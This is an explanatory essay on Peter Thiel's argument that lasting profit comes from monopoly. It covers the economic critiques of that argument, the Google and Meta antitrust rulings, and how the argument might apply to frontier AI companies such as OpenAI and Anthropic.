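# "Competition Is for Losers": Peter Thiel's case for monopoly, and how it applies to AI companies

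## What Thiel argues

The *Wall Street Journal* published Peter Thiel's essay *Competition Is for Losers* on 12 September 2014. Thiel is an American investor who co-founded the payments company PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir and made the first outside investment in Facebook. He argues that a company earns lasting profit only if no rival can closely match what it does, so founders should aim for monopoly and avoid competition. He also argues that the public gains from such monopolies. The argument can now be applied to companies that train AI models, though it is uncertain whether any of them can hold such a position and whether fewer competitors would make AI development safer.

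The ideas date from a course on startups that Thiel taught in Stanford University's computer science department in spring 2012. Blake Masters, a law student who sat in on the course, posted his notes online, and Thiel told Knowledge at Wharton that 300,000 to 400,000 people read them. Thiel and Masters reworked the notes into a book, *Zero to One*, which came out four days after the essay. Its title contrasts inventing something (going from 0 to 1) with copying it (going from 1 to n). The essay is a lightly cut version of the book's third chapter, *All Happy Companies Are Different*. The newspaper wrote the blunter headline, but Thiel soon adopted it. That autumn he built a Stanford lecture, *Competition is for Losers* (2014), around the phrase, in a course hosted by Sam Altman, who later co-founded OpenAI. In RealClearReligion's *Competition Is for Losers* (2015), he offered it as advice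 to his younger self.

### Perfect competition and two senses of monopoly

Perfect competition is a textbook market where many firms sell the same product, anyone can enter, and no firm can set its price. When firms earn extra profit, others enter, supply grows, and the price falls until the extra profit is gone. If too many enter, some fail and the price recovers. In the long run no firm earns an economic profit, which is what remains after all costs, including what the owners' money and time would have earned elsewhere. For example, a restaurant owner who clears $80,000 a year earns no economic profit if she could have made $60,000 in a salaried job and $20,000 by investing the savings she put into the kitchen. She still has an income, which is easy to forget when Thiel tells students that people in very competitive businesses often make no money.

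For an economist, a monopoly is a market with a single seller, who can set the price. What makes monopoly matter is market power, the ability to hold a price above the cost of supplying one more unit. In Masters's *Notes Essays* (2012), the published notes from the Stanford course, there is a standard measure of it, the Lerner index:

(price − marginal cost) / price

The Lerner index measures a firm's market power as the gap between its price and its marginal cost, divided by its price. Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. A firm in perfect competition scores 0, because competition pushes its price down to marginal cost. A firm that charges $10 for an additional unit that costs it $4 to supply scores 0.6.

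Thiel defines "monopoly" differently from economists. In his *Wall Street Journal* essay, he excludes "illegal bullies" and "government favorites" and reserves the word for a company so good at what it does that no other firm offers a close substitute. This leaves out many monopolies that an economist would count, such as a firm with an exclusive state licence. It also includes companies that still have rivals, such as Google, his main example, although Microsoft and Yahoo both ran search engines when he wrote. Mises Wire's *Peter Thiel on Monopoly and Competition* calls the headline misleading because the "competition" Thiel attacks is only the textbook model of perfect competition. But Thiel thinks this model describes a good part of the economy. He told the Stanford students that there are exactly two kinds of business, perfectly competitive ones and monopolies, with "shockingly little"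 in between.

### Creating value and keeping it

Thiel's argument starts from a formula he gave in the lecture, in which a valuable company creates X dollars of value for the world and keeps Y percent of it. He calls X and Y "completely independent variables", meaning that you can't infer the size of one from the size of the other. A business that creates $100 billion of value and keeps 1% of it gets $1 billion, while one that creates $10 billion and keeps 20% gets $2 billion.

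Thiel illustrates this by comparing US airlines with Google in 2012. The average one-way fare was $178, and the airlines made 37 cents per passenger trip, or about 0.2% of the fare. Google brought in $50 billion, against the airlines' $160 billion, but kept 21% of it as profit. At those margins, Google earned roughly $10.5 billion and the airlines about a third of a billion. Investors valued Google at three times all the US airlines combined. Yet Thiel supposes that most people, if forced to choose, would give up search engines before air travel, so the airlines probably have the larger X.

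These figures illustrate Y but don't measure it. A profit margin is a share of revenue, while Y is a share of all the value a company creates, much of which doesn't appear in the company's accounts. For example, a passenger who would have paid $400 for the $178 seat is $222 better off, a gain economists call consumer surplus. Competition among airlines leaves much of this surplus with passengers.

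Thiel thinks inventors normally capture almost none of the value they create. Einstein did not get rich from relativity, the Wright brothers did not get rich from the aeroplane, and most of the railway companies went bankrupt. British textile mills became 5 to 7% more efficient every year from about 1780 to 1850, but competition among hundreds of mill owners passed the gains on to others. In 1850 the landed aristocracy still held most of the country's wealth. In 250 years of industrial history, Thiel finds only two broad groups of innovators who made money from their inventions. One group built large companies that were hard to assemble and controlled many stages of production, such as Ford, Standard Oil, Tesla and SpaceX, and the other makes software.

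### Why firms misdescribe their markets

Thiel argues that the wide gap between monopoly and competition is hard to see because firms at both ends have reasons to hide where they stand. A monopoly wants to avoid regulators, so it describes its market as very large and full of rivals. To attract investors, a company in a crowded market defines its market so narrowly that it appears to be the only firm there.

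Google's market share depends heavily on how its market is defined. As of May 2014 it had about 68% of the search market. If it calls itself an advertising company, its share is much smaller. American search advertising was worth $17 billion a year and global advertising $495 billion, so even if Google had earned all the American search revenue, it would have had only 3.4% of the global advertising market. If it calls itself a technology company, its share is smaller still. Its products other than search advertising earned $2.35 billion in 2012, and its consumer gadgets earned only a fraction of that, which gives it less than 0.24% of a $964 billion worldwide consumer technology market. Regulators will see a dominant firm if they treat Google as a search company. In the 2012 course, Thiel applied the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to the search market. The index adds up the squares of the firms'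 market shares, and a total above 0.25 counts as highly concentrated. Google's share, then 66.4%, contributes 0.44 on its own.

The opposite case is a British restaurant in Palo Alto. Its founder can truthfully tell investors that nobody else in town serves British food. But the restaurant can charge more for that only if some residents want British food so much that they wouldn't go to the Indian or sushi place down the road instead, and Thiel doubts that such people exist. In the book, he and Masters write that the struggling firm describes its market as the intersection of several markets (British food, restaurants, Palo Alto), while the monopolist describes its market as the union of several (search, phones, wearable computers, self-driving cars). In both cases, the market's real boundary depends on what customers would switch to.

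Thiel also thinks that people enter crowded fields because they imitate one another and take a crowd as proof that the prize is worth having. He gives himself as an example. After law school he interviewed for a clerkship at the US Supreme Court and was devastated when he didn't get it. He now believes that the clerkship would have kept him from starting a company. His business example is the long fight between Microsoft and Google, which copied each other's browsers, search engines, office software and operating systems. By January 2013 Apple was worth $500 billion, more than the other two combined, at $467 billion.

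### Four sources of monopoly, and a small start

Thiel names four things that protect a company from close substitutes, and says that most monopolies combine several of them.

The most substantial is proprietary technology, which nobody else can use. His rule of thumb is that it should be ten times better than the next best thing in some important way, since buyers may not notice a smaller improvement or bother to switch for it. eBay sellers used to wait seven to ten days for a cheque to clear, and PayPal moved the money more than ten times as fast. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* gives the example of early search engines, where nobody remembers whether Lycos was slightly better than AltaVista, because Google was so far ahead of both.

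Network effects arise when a product becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. A new social network with better features than Facebook still lacks the user's friends. Such products are hard to start because they have to be useful to the first person who joins.

Economies of scale favour firms with high fixed costs and low marginal costs. If a program costs $10 million to write and almost nothing to copy, the cost per customer is $100 with 100,000 customers and $10 with a million. The larger seller can therefore undercut the smaller one and still earn more on each sale. Thiel considers software unusually profitable for this reason.

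Thiel trusts brand least of the sources of monopoly. Brand does have a real effect, since customers pay more for an Apple device than for an otherwise identical one. But he says he does not understand how branding works and never invests in a company whose only advantage is its brand.

Thiel advises founders to start with a very small market, take most of it and then expand into the markets next to it. Facebook opened to about 10,000 people at Harvard and reached 60% of them in ten days. PayPal went after about 20,000 heavy sellers on eBay and won between a quarter and a third of them within three months. Amazon sold only books at first. The rule in *Zero to One* is "Always err on the side of starting too small." Wrangles (2020), in *Peter Thiel's Zero to One explains why 'big tech' dominates*, reads this as an open admission that founders should exploit market inequality. The clean-energy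 startups of 2005 to 2008 did the reverse, opening their presentations with the trillions of dollars that the world spends on energy. On Thiel's account, they therefore faced more competitors than they could even identify. Derek Sivers's notes on *Zero to One* include a related warning about founders who talk of winning 1% of a $100 billion market.

The British restaurant also has a small market to itself, but diners in Palo Alto have plenty of other places to eat, whereas the eBay sellers had an urgent need and only a slow alternative. A market can also be too small. PayPal's first product sent money between Palm Pilots, the handheld organisers of the time, and had no competitors because hardly anyone wanted to do that.

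### The last mover

A monopoly that lasts two years is worth little to its owners. In the 1980s, disk drive makers kept inventing much better drives, which helped buyers, but each new leader lost the market to the next and the companies disappeared. Thiel therefore tells founders to worry less about being the first mover, the company that opens a market, than about being the last mover, the company that makes the last great advance in it and then keeps the profits for years. Microsoft held that position in operating systems for decades, and Google took it in search although other search engines came first.

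The reasoning rests on how investors value a business. *Zero to One* gives the usual definition: a business is worth the sum of all the money it will make in future, with each year's money discounted because a dollar later is worth less than a dollar now. At a discount rate r, a payment C that arrives in t years is worth

C / (1 + r)^t

today. Take a rate of 10%. A company that earns $100 a year for three years and then loses its market is worth $90.91 + $82.64 + $75.13, or about $249. Another company earns nothing for five years and then $100 a year for twenty. Its first payment, six years off, is worth only $56 now and its last only $9, but the twenty together come to about $529. The company with no profits to show for five years is worth more than twice as much as the one that was profitable at once.

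When a company is growing fast, more of its value comes from cash it will generate in later years. In March 2001 PayPal was 27 months old and growing at 100% a year, and Thiel discounted its future cash at about 30%. At that pace, each year's cash is worth about 1.5 times as much in today's money as the previous year's (2 divided by 1.3). Growth has to slow at some point, or the company's value would be infinite, but Thiel still found that three quarters of PayPal's value came from cash it would generate in 2011 and later. Whether a company will still lead its market in ten years therefore matters more to its value than next quarter's growth, but it is much harder to know, and a founder can't learn it from this calculation.

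### Why society is supposed to gain

Thiel accepts that monopoly profits benefit a company's owners at its customers' expense, and says that monopolies deserve their bad reputation "in a world where nothing changes". In such a world, a monopolist only collects rent, like a player of the board game Monopoly, who can buy streets but cannot invent a better kind of house. Masters's notes from the course list the usual criticisms in more detail: a monopolist tends to produce less and charge more, may charge groups different prices to capture more of their consumer surplus, and may stop innovating because it profits anyway.

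Thiel replies that the real world changes. An inventor who wins a monopoly has added something that did not exist before, and customers who dislike the price are no worse off than they were. He cites Apple's profits on the iPhone as an example. He points out that governments accept this principle when they grant patents, even while their antitrust lawyers pursue monopolists. He also argues that old monopolies do not block new ones forever, since Microsoft's software overtook IBM's hardware and Apple's phones then cut into Microsoft's dominance. The prospect of years of monopoly profit gives people a reason to invent, and the profit then pays for long research projects that a firm struggling to cover each month's expenses could not attempt.

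Thiel argues that competition also affects how companies behave. A restaurant on a crowded street pays the minimum wage and has the owner's children wash dishes, because any kindness that raises its costs could put it out of business. Google is secure enough to think about its workers and its effect on the world, though Thiel concedes that its old motto, "Don't be evil", was partly a branding ploy. He shows that a secure company can behave well, but he doesn't show that it will.

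This case is in tension with Thiel's advice to founders. In this argument, the public benefits because new companies keep displacing old ones, but the last mover aims to avoid being displaced. Thiel nearly acknowledges this in the lecture, where he says that a lot of future innovation by other people is great for society but usually bad for your business.

His argument combines a description, a piece of advice and a claim about society, which have to be judged separately. He says that lasting economic profit comes from having no close substitutes, and he advises founders to seek such a position. Someone could accept the description but reject the advice, if few of those who try succeed and the rest would have done better in an ordinary business. He also claims that monopolies won by invention benefit everyone. Testing that claim requires evidence about prices, research and the entry of new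 firms, because a company's profits can't be used to measure how much others benefit. The disk-drive makers, for example, earned little lasting profit, but their customers did very well.

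## What economists dispute

Economists who reviewed Thiel's essay and book objected first to his vocabulary. A writer in Mises Wire argues that the things Thiel praises (inventing, outselling rivals, earning more) are competition in the ordinary sense of the word. This writer belongs to the Austrian school of economics, which calls a market competitive if the law lets anyone enter or leave it. A reviewer for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, uses nearly the same definition and reserves the word "monopoly" for a single firm that legal barriers protect from entrants. The reviewer argues that Thiel's "monopolies" form a competitive system when they compete with one another or face possible entrants.

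Thiel could accept all of this, since he criticizes only the textbook model. His advice to founders would stay the same if he replaced "monopoly" with "a business that no rival can closely match". The critics' definition also has a drawback. If only a legal barrier can create a monopoly, then a firm without one is not a monopoly even if it handles nine in ten searches and raises its advertising prices at will, no matter how much this harms its customers.

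### Value, revenue and profit

The Cato reviewer has a stronger objection to Thiel's claim that airlines create more value than Google. The reviewer says Thiel equates a company's value with its revenue or profit, whereas economists look at what buyers gain. A search is free, so everything the user would have paid for it is consumer surplus. On this view, Google very likely creates much more value than Thiel assumes.

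The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers tried to measure such gains in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being* (2019). They asked large samples of Americans whether they would give up a type of online service for a year for a given sum, varied the sum, and estimated the amount at which half would accept. Their 2017 estimate for search engines was $17,530. This overstates Google's own contribution because people were asked about losing every search engine, and a user who lost only Google could switch to Bing.

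The objection changes Thiel's numbers more than his conclusion. Suppose users and advertisers gained $200 billion from Google in 2012, beyond what they paid. Adding Google's profit of roughly $10.5 billion gives about $210 billion of value, of which Google kept 5%, well below its 21% profit margin. Profit would still be a poor guide to the value a company creates, which was Thiel's main point. He had also guessed at what people would rather give up, which is the same question the economists ask.

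The reviewer also faults Thiel for comparing the revenues of venture-backed companies with American gross domestic product (GDP), which gives him "an astounding 21 percent". GDP counts only value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it bought from other firms. A company that buys $80 of parts and sells the finished product for $100 adds $20 to GDP, so comparing sales with GDP makes these companies look larger than they are.

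A third, weaker charge comes from a writer at Econlib, an economics website, who says Thiel confuses economic profit with accounting profit and is therefore puzzled that some owners in competitive industries are rich. But the writer was relying on the Slate Star Codex review of *Zero to One*. A commenter who had the book pointed out that Thiel correctly says perfect competition eliminates economic profit, and that he never expresses this puzzlement.

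### Being different is not enough

Thiel sees almost nothing between perfect competition and monopoly, but economists have had a model of that middle ground since 1933, when Edward Chamberlin published *The Theory of Monopolistic Competition*. In Chamberlin's model, every firm sells something slightly different, so each has some power over its price. But anyone can enter with another variation, and firms keep entering until economic profit is gone.

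If a café's rent, equipment and owner's time cost $100,000 a year, and each meal costs $6 to supply and sells for $11, the café breaks even at 20,000 meals a year. If it sells 30,000, it earns an economic profit of $50,000. Other people notice and open cafés nearby, each with its own menu. Even if the price stays at $11, the first café's sales fall, and new cafés keep opening until it sells only 20,000 meals. Its economic profit is then zero, although it still charges well above the cost of one more meal and its Lerner index is still 0.45 (5 divided by 11).

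Publishing works in much the same way. Copyright gives a publisher the sole right to sell a particular Asian cookbook, but a cook who finds it too expensive can buy a different one. The publisher may therefore earn nothing beyond its costs, despite its legal monopoly.

Chamberlin's model doesn't refute Thiel, whose own example of a British restaurant in Palo Alto fits it. But it does rule out a careless reading of Thiel, that a founder only has to be different. Lasting economic profit also requires a barrier that keeps near-substitutes from entering later, and a product being unique today doesn't show whether that barrier exists.

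### Who has more reason to invent?

Thiel's claim about society closely follows the economist Joseph Schumpeter. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), Schumpeter argued that the competition that matters comes from new products and methods, which destroy old firms instead of reducing their profit margins. Like Thiel, he thought large firms with market power could drive progress.

Kenneth Arrow argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that an unthreatened monopolist has less incentive to invent than an outsider. Suppose such a monopolist earns 100 a year, and an invention would raise that to 150. The monopolist gains only 50, because the new profit replaces profit it already had. An outsider who used the same invention to take over the market would gain the whole 150. If the invention costs 80 a year to develop, only the outsider would pay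 for it.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery described the opposite case in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982). Suppose the outsider would share the market with the monopolist, and price competition would leave each firm with a profit of 60. The monopolist would earn 150 if it got the invention first and 60 if the outsider did, so it would pay up to 90 to prevent entry. The outsider would pay at most 60 to get in. The monopolist can outbid it because a single seller earns 150, while two competing sellers earn 120 between them. Buyers keep part of the difference through lower prices.

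The monopolist's incentive therefore depends on what happens if it does nothing. If it expects to keep its 100, it has little reason to invent. If a rival threatens to enter, the monopolist has a strong reason to act, but it may buy the rival or pay it to stay away instead of inventing.

Mitsuru Igami estimated the strength of these forces in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017), using the hard disk drive industry, one of Thiel's examples. Igami modelled firms' decisions to enter, innovate and leave between 1981 and 1998, as the industry moved from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. Established makers had a strong motive to enter the new market before entrants did, and could develop the new drives more cheaply, but they were still slower to do so. Igami attributes at least 57% of the gap between them and the entrants to reluctance to take sales from their own older products, which is Arrow's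 effect. However, the disk drive industry had no firm as dominant as Google, and such a firm might weigh the two motives differently.

### Evidence on competition and invention

In *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005), Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom and colleagues looked for a general pattern across 311 British listed companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. For each industry and year, they measured competition as one minus the average Lerner index, estimated from company accounts, and innovation by American patents, giving more weight to those that later inventors cited often. Because successful inventions can change how competitive an industry is, they also used outside shocks, such as Margaret Thatcher's privatisations and the creation of the European single market.

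Patenting first rose with competition and then fell, peaking at a competition index of about 0.95, where firms kept roughly 5% of their sales as profit after paying for capital. The explanation depends on how close the firms in an industry are in technology. When they are level, tougher competition makes staying level less profitable, so each firm tries harder to pull ahead. A firm that has fallen behind has less reason to try, because tough competition will reduce the profit from catching up. Many industries stay level under moderate competition, but very intense competition leaves more of them with a leader and discouraged followers, so patenting falls.

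This result supports part of Thiel's case, since the prospect of low profits can discourage invention. But it does not support monopoly as an ideal, because patenting also fell as competition weakened. Most of the industries lay within a few hundredths of the peak, and a company with Google's margins would have fallen far outside that range.

Later studies found different relationships between competition and patenting. Aamir Rafique Hashmi, in *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited* (2013), found a mildly negative relationship among American manufacturers. He suggested that the result differed because firms in British industries were closer to one another technologically. Juan Correa reexamined the British data in *Innovation and Competition: An Unstable Relationship* (2012) and found a break in the early 1980s, around the time the United States created a specialised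 patent appeals court. More competition was associated with more patenting before the break, but he found no relationship afterwards. In 2014, Correa and Carmine Ornaghi found a positive relationship among American manufacturers. Because the results depend so much on the country, period and method, economists cannot use the curve to determine the best number of competitors.

The 1956 settlement of an antitrust suit against the Bell System, the telephone monopoly owned by AT&T, offers a cleaner test. Bell is perhaps the best example of a monopoly that paid for great research, since its laboratories invented the transistor. In the settlement, it agreed to license its 7,820 existing patents without charge. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), by Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler and colleagues, compares the Bell patents with others from the same year and technical field that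 inventors had cited about as often before the settlement. It counts how often companies other than Bell cited each group in new patents, as a sign that someone was building on the invention.

Citations to the Bell patents rose by about 17% relative to the others in the first five years, and young and small companies accounted for much of the increase. The whole increase came from outside telecommunications. The settlement barred Bell from most other industries, so newcomers there could use its inventions without competing against it. The study found no effect in telephone equipment, where Bell remained both the dominant supplier and the main customer, because a free licence was of little use to a company with nobody to sell to.

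The government removed that obstacle when it broke up Bell in 1984. In *The Breakup of the Bell System and Its Impact on US Innovation* (2022), Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer, who also co-wrote the 1956 study, found that American patenting in telecommunications rose by roughly a fifth after the breakup, and that companies unrelated to Bell produced the increase.

The Bell cases fit Thiel's claim that monopoly profits can pay for long research projects, but other inventors invented more once Bell lost control of its patents and later of its market. The 1956 settlement is a limited guide to policy because it let others use inventions that already existed, and companies that expected the government to do this regularly might invest less in new ones.

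### Google and the decade without a challenger

American courts have since examined two of Thiel's examples. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search. US law allows a company to win a monopoly with a better product, but not to keep one by shutting rivals out. In the later opinion on remedies, *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) repeated that Google had the best search engine in the industry and credited its skilled engineers and steady innovation. Google had also paid browser makers, phone makers and wireless carriers to make it the exclusive default search engine on their products.

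The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) sets out his findings. Google's payments reached $26.3 billion in 2021, almost four times all its other search costs combined. The exclusive defaults covered about half of American searches. These defaults mattered because search engines learn from their users' queries and clicks, so a company with few users finds it hard to improve. Google trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of user data, an amount Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect. In a sample of 3.7 million distinct search phrases over one week, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Microsoft's Bing.

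The case also supplies evidence on prices and entry. Google raised the prices of its text advertisements, often by 5% to 15% at a time, without considering rivals' prices. Venture capitalists treated search as a "no fly zone". Neeva, a search company founded by a former Google executive, raised money and built its own index of the web, but it could not get efficient distribution and closed within four years of launching its search engine. Google paid $20 billion in 2022 to Apple, which could have built a search engine, and Mehta found that the money helped to keep Apple out of the market. This resembles Gilbert and Newbery's example, in which a monopolist pays more to prevent entry than the entrant could expect to earn.

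Thiel's definition of monopoly excludes "illegal bullies", but when he published his essay in 2014, Google had been paying Apple for exclusivity for nine years. His distinction sorts companies into good and bad monopolies, and Google was both. Even Vaheesan (2026), a critic of the company, accepts in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that it got ahead by being better. Google then protected its lead partly by unlawful means. It is harder to settle how much of the lead came from being better and how much from breaking the law. Google already had 80% of American searches in 2009, compared with 89% in 2020, and Mehta could not find that the illegal contracts explained enough of its dominance to justify breaking it up.

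For more than a decade before AI chatbots arrived, no new technology displaced Google. No witness at the original trial described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing made them central to the case. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. Google adapted by adding AI-written summaries to its results, which raised American searches by 1.5% to 2%. Mehta concluded that chatbots were not yet close to replacing search engines but might still change the market.

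His remedy, in September 2025, reflected that uncertainty. He banned exclusive contracts for six years and ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors, including AI companies that plan to compete in search. He let Google keep its Chrome browser and continue paying to be the default. Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025) attributes the mild outcome to competition from AI. This is only part of the explanation, since Mehta also rejected the sale of Chrome for lack of proof of causation, and allowed the payments largely because ending them could hurt phone and browser makers.

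Both sides appealed. Google wants the whole ruling overturned, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The government wants the appeals court to reconsider a ban on default payments, arguing that Google could use its monopoly profits to stifle the challenge from AI while it is still new. Schnitzer signed the *Brief of Economists and Legal & Technology Scholars as Amici Curiae* (2026), which supports the government. The two sides jointly asked the court to hear them as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

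If chatbots displace Google search, Thiel will have been right that old monopolies fall, but advertisers and would-be rivals will have faced a long and costly wait. Google's decline also wouldn't show that markets end monopolies without antitrust enforcement. Microsoft, Thiel's example of a monopoly that lost its dominance, faced antitrust action as well as new technology. In 2001, the appeals court now handling Google's case held that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly.

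### Meta and the moving boundary

Facebook's owner, Meta, fared better. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued in 2020, alleging that Meta had preserved a monopoly in "personal social networking", partly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025. He wrote in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* that separating social networking from social media might once have made sense, but that the wall between them "has since broken down".

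The Cato reviewer had called market boundaries essentially arbitrary, but Boasberg treated the boundary in this case as a question of fact about what users would switch to. According to Kellogg Hansen (2025), a law firm that defended Meta, he relied on field experiments, app outages and India's ban on TikTok. In each, people moved in significant numbers between Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. Steptoe's *Musings on Meta* quotes his finding that the four had "evolved to have nearly identical" features.

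TikTok's challenge to Facebook is better evidence for Thiel's claim that monopolies give way to new inventions. Network effects protected Facebook, but TikTok got around them by using an algorithm to fill its feed with videos, many from strangers. Meta then rebuilt its own apps along similar lines, so the product changed even for people who never left.

The ruling leaves open how long Meta's earlier position lasted and what the acquisitions did to competition. The FTC had to prove that Meta holds a monopoly now, whatever power it had in 2012 or 2014, according to a summary by Sullivan & Cromwell, another law firm. An independent Instagram might have challenged Facebook years before TikTok did, and a judgment about the market in 2025 can't rule that out. A company can also lose its monopoly in the legal sense and still earn large economic profits while facing several rivals.

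The FTC appealed. Meta answered that friends' posts now make up less than 15% of what users see in Facebook's feed and 5% on Instagram, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the FTC was still asking the appeals court to reinstate the suit.

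## Whether the advice works for founders and AI companies

Thiel's advice reached many founders through Y Combinator, a startup funding and coaching programme that Sam Altman ran from 2014 to 2019. In *Startup Playbook* (2015), Altman wrote that Y Combinator asks how a company will one day be a monopoly. He credited the term to Thiel and used it to mean a business that grows more powerful with scale and is hard to copy. In *Sam Altman on Loving Community, Hating Coworking, and the Hunt for Talent*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler, he complained that venture capital firms tell startups to build differentiated products, network effects, a brand and economies of scale, but almost never do so themselves. This list is close to Thiel's four sources of monopoly, although business schools taught most of it long before he did.

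The journalist Keach Hagey writes in an extract from *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Altman, that Thiel also backed Altman's first venture fund and remained a mentor to him. OpenAI named Thiel among its donors when it launched as a non-profit in December 2015.

Thiel's influence on OpenAI's strategy is less certain. The journalist Karen Hao makes the connection in *Empire of AI* (2025), a critical history of the company. According to Melchor Fernandez's *"Empire of AI" by Karen Hao*, the book describes Altman as seeking a monopoly under Thiel's influence, by making a product ten times better than any other and moving relentlessly fast. But OpenAI's pursuit of size has another explanation. *The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025) recounts how the company had found that AI models improve predictably with more data, more computing power and larger models.

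OpenAI also departed from Thiel's advice. It set out to counter DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which had a head start. Wink writes in *Empire of AI*, a set of notes on Hao's book, that OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT in November 2022 because of a false rumour that a rival, Anthropic, was developing a chatbot. OpenAI planned for at most 100,000 users and had a million within five days. Altman passed Thiel's advice on to others, but fear of a competitor helped produce OpenAI's most successful product.

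### Testing the advice on startups

In a 2014 interview for Knowledge at Wharton, the management professor Adam Grant asked Thiel whether his advice meant that the founders of Google and Facebook should have stayed out of their markets. Google came after AltaVista and Ask Jeeves, and Facebook came after Friendster and MySpace. Thiel replied that a company can enter an existing field if it makes a breakthrough in "one really key dimension". Google had an algorithm that automated the ranking of web pages, and Facebook was the first social network to capture people's real identities. An earlier company, SocialNet, had expected its users to appear as invented characters, such as a dog or a cat.

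This is a reasonable account of both companies, but it could make the advice impossible to refute. Every successful company differs from its rivals in some way, so anyone looking back can call one of those differences the key one. Failed companies had new ideas too. SocialNet's characters were new, and Neeva, which could not get distribution, offered search without advertising. To test the advice, a founder would have to name the key dimension in advance and predict how much better the product would be. Thiel's tenfold rule allows this for PayPal, since anyone can count the days a payment takes. But it is hard to see how anyone would have measured the advantage of real identity before Facebook succeeded.

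Reid Hoffman founded SocialNet, and later worked with Thiel at PayPal and co-founded LinkedIn. In *Entrepreneurship And Competition In Peter Thiel's Zero To One*, Hoffman (2014) called Thiel's argument ingenious but said it would be a shame if it became conventional wisdom. Hoffman's podcast, Masters of Scale, has since promoted the same argument. *Escape the competition* introduces an episode with Thiel by telling listeners that their goal is to escape the competition altogether.

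Most of Thiel's examples are companies that won, so they can't show how often his advice works. *Pioneer Advantage: Marketing Logic or Marketing Legend?* (1993), by Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis, shows how misleading such a selection can be. Earlier studies had left out companies that failed, and concluded that the first company in a market tends to keep a large share of it. Golder and Tellis used historical records to study about 500 brands in 50 product categories, including those that failed. Almost half of the pioneers had failed, and the early market leaders had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers. These results support Thiel's view that being first matters little. They fit less well with his advice to avoid competition, because the successful latecomers entered markets that other companies had already opened.

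Jorge Guzman and Aishen Li tested the value of being different more directly in *Measuring Founding Strategy* (2023). They took startups listed in Crunchbase, a database of young companies, and found early versions of their websites in the Internet Archive. They gave a startup a higher score the less its website's text resembled that of any public company from the same period. Startups with higher scores raised more money in their first funding rounds and were more likely to be acquired or go public.

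This study includes startups that failed, and it measures difference before anyone knows the outcome, so it avoids both problems with Thiel's examples. However, better founders may choose more original ideas and would have done well anyway. An acquisition is also weak evidence of a lasting monopoly, since many startups sell themselves to the large companies they might have challenged.

Founders also have to consider their odds. In *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship* (2010), Robert Hall and Susan Woodward studied venture-backed American companies. The founders made $5.8 million on average, but almost three quarters of them received nothing when their investors cashed out or the company closed. Hall and Woodward calculated that a fairly cautious person with less than $700,000 in savings would have been better off in a salaried job. An investor can back dozens of companies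 and let one success pay for the failures, but a founder usually has only one. Thiel's advice therefore suits investors better than most founders. He came close to saying so when he told Grant that the hundredth employee at Google did better than the founders of most venture-backed startups.

### Why the form of competition matters

Frontier AI companies, which train models at or near the highest available capability, are a current test of Thiel's ideas. Several of them sell similar products, but their profits also depend heavily on how they compete.

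Suppose buyers will pay P = 100 − Q per unit when sellers offer Q units in total, and each unit costs 10 to supply. A single seller maximizes its profit by offering 45 units at a price of 55. It makes 45 on each unit, or 2,025 in all.

Now suppose three sellers each decide how much to supply, which economists call Cournot competition. If two of them supply 22.5 units each, the third can sell q units at a price of 55 − q, for a profit of q × (45 − q). That profit is highest when q is also 22.5. The price is then 32.5, and each seller earns about 506.

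In Bertrand competition, the sellers choose prices instead, and buyers of identical products all go to the cheapest. If the price is 32.5, a seller who cuts it to 32 wins the whole market of 68 units and earns 1,496 instead of 506. The others then undercut that price, and the cuts continue until the price reaches 10 and nobody makes a profit.

| Market | Price | Units sold | Profit per seller | Consumer surplus |
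|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seller | 55 | 45 | 2,025 | 1,013 |
| Three sellers choosing quantities | 32.5 | 67.5 | 506 | 2,278 |
| Three sellers undercutting one another | 10 | 90 | 0 | 4,050 |

The cost of entering the market changes the result again. If each seller must first spend 400 to develop its product, three sellers who compete by choosing how much to produce still keep about 106 each. A fourth seller would stay out, because its entry would reduce each seller's profit before that cost to 324, less than the 400 it must spend. Three sellers who undercut one another's prices would each lose the 400.

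David Kreps and José Scheinkman connected the two kinds of competition in *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes* (1983). In their model, companies build capacity first and set prices afterwards. A company that is already selling all it can produce gains nothing by undercutting its rivals, so companies can stay profitable even when they compete on price. This matters for AI companies because they have to arrange for data centres before they know how much demand to expect.

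### Three forecasts for AI companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects something like the Cournot result. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that the industry would have three or perhaps four main companies, with profit margins above zero. He compares the industry to cloud computing, where entry takes so much money and skill that few companies attempt it, and a newcomer would reduce the profits that attracted it. He expects AI companies to differ more than cloud companies do, because each company's models are good at different things.

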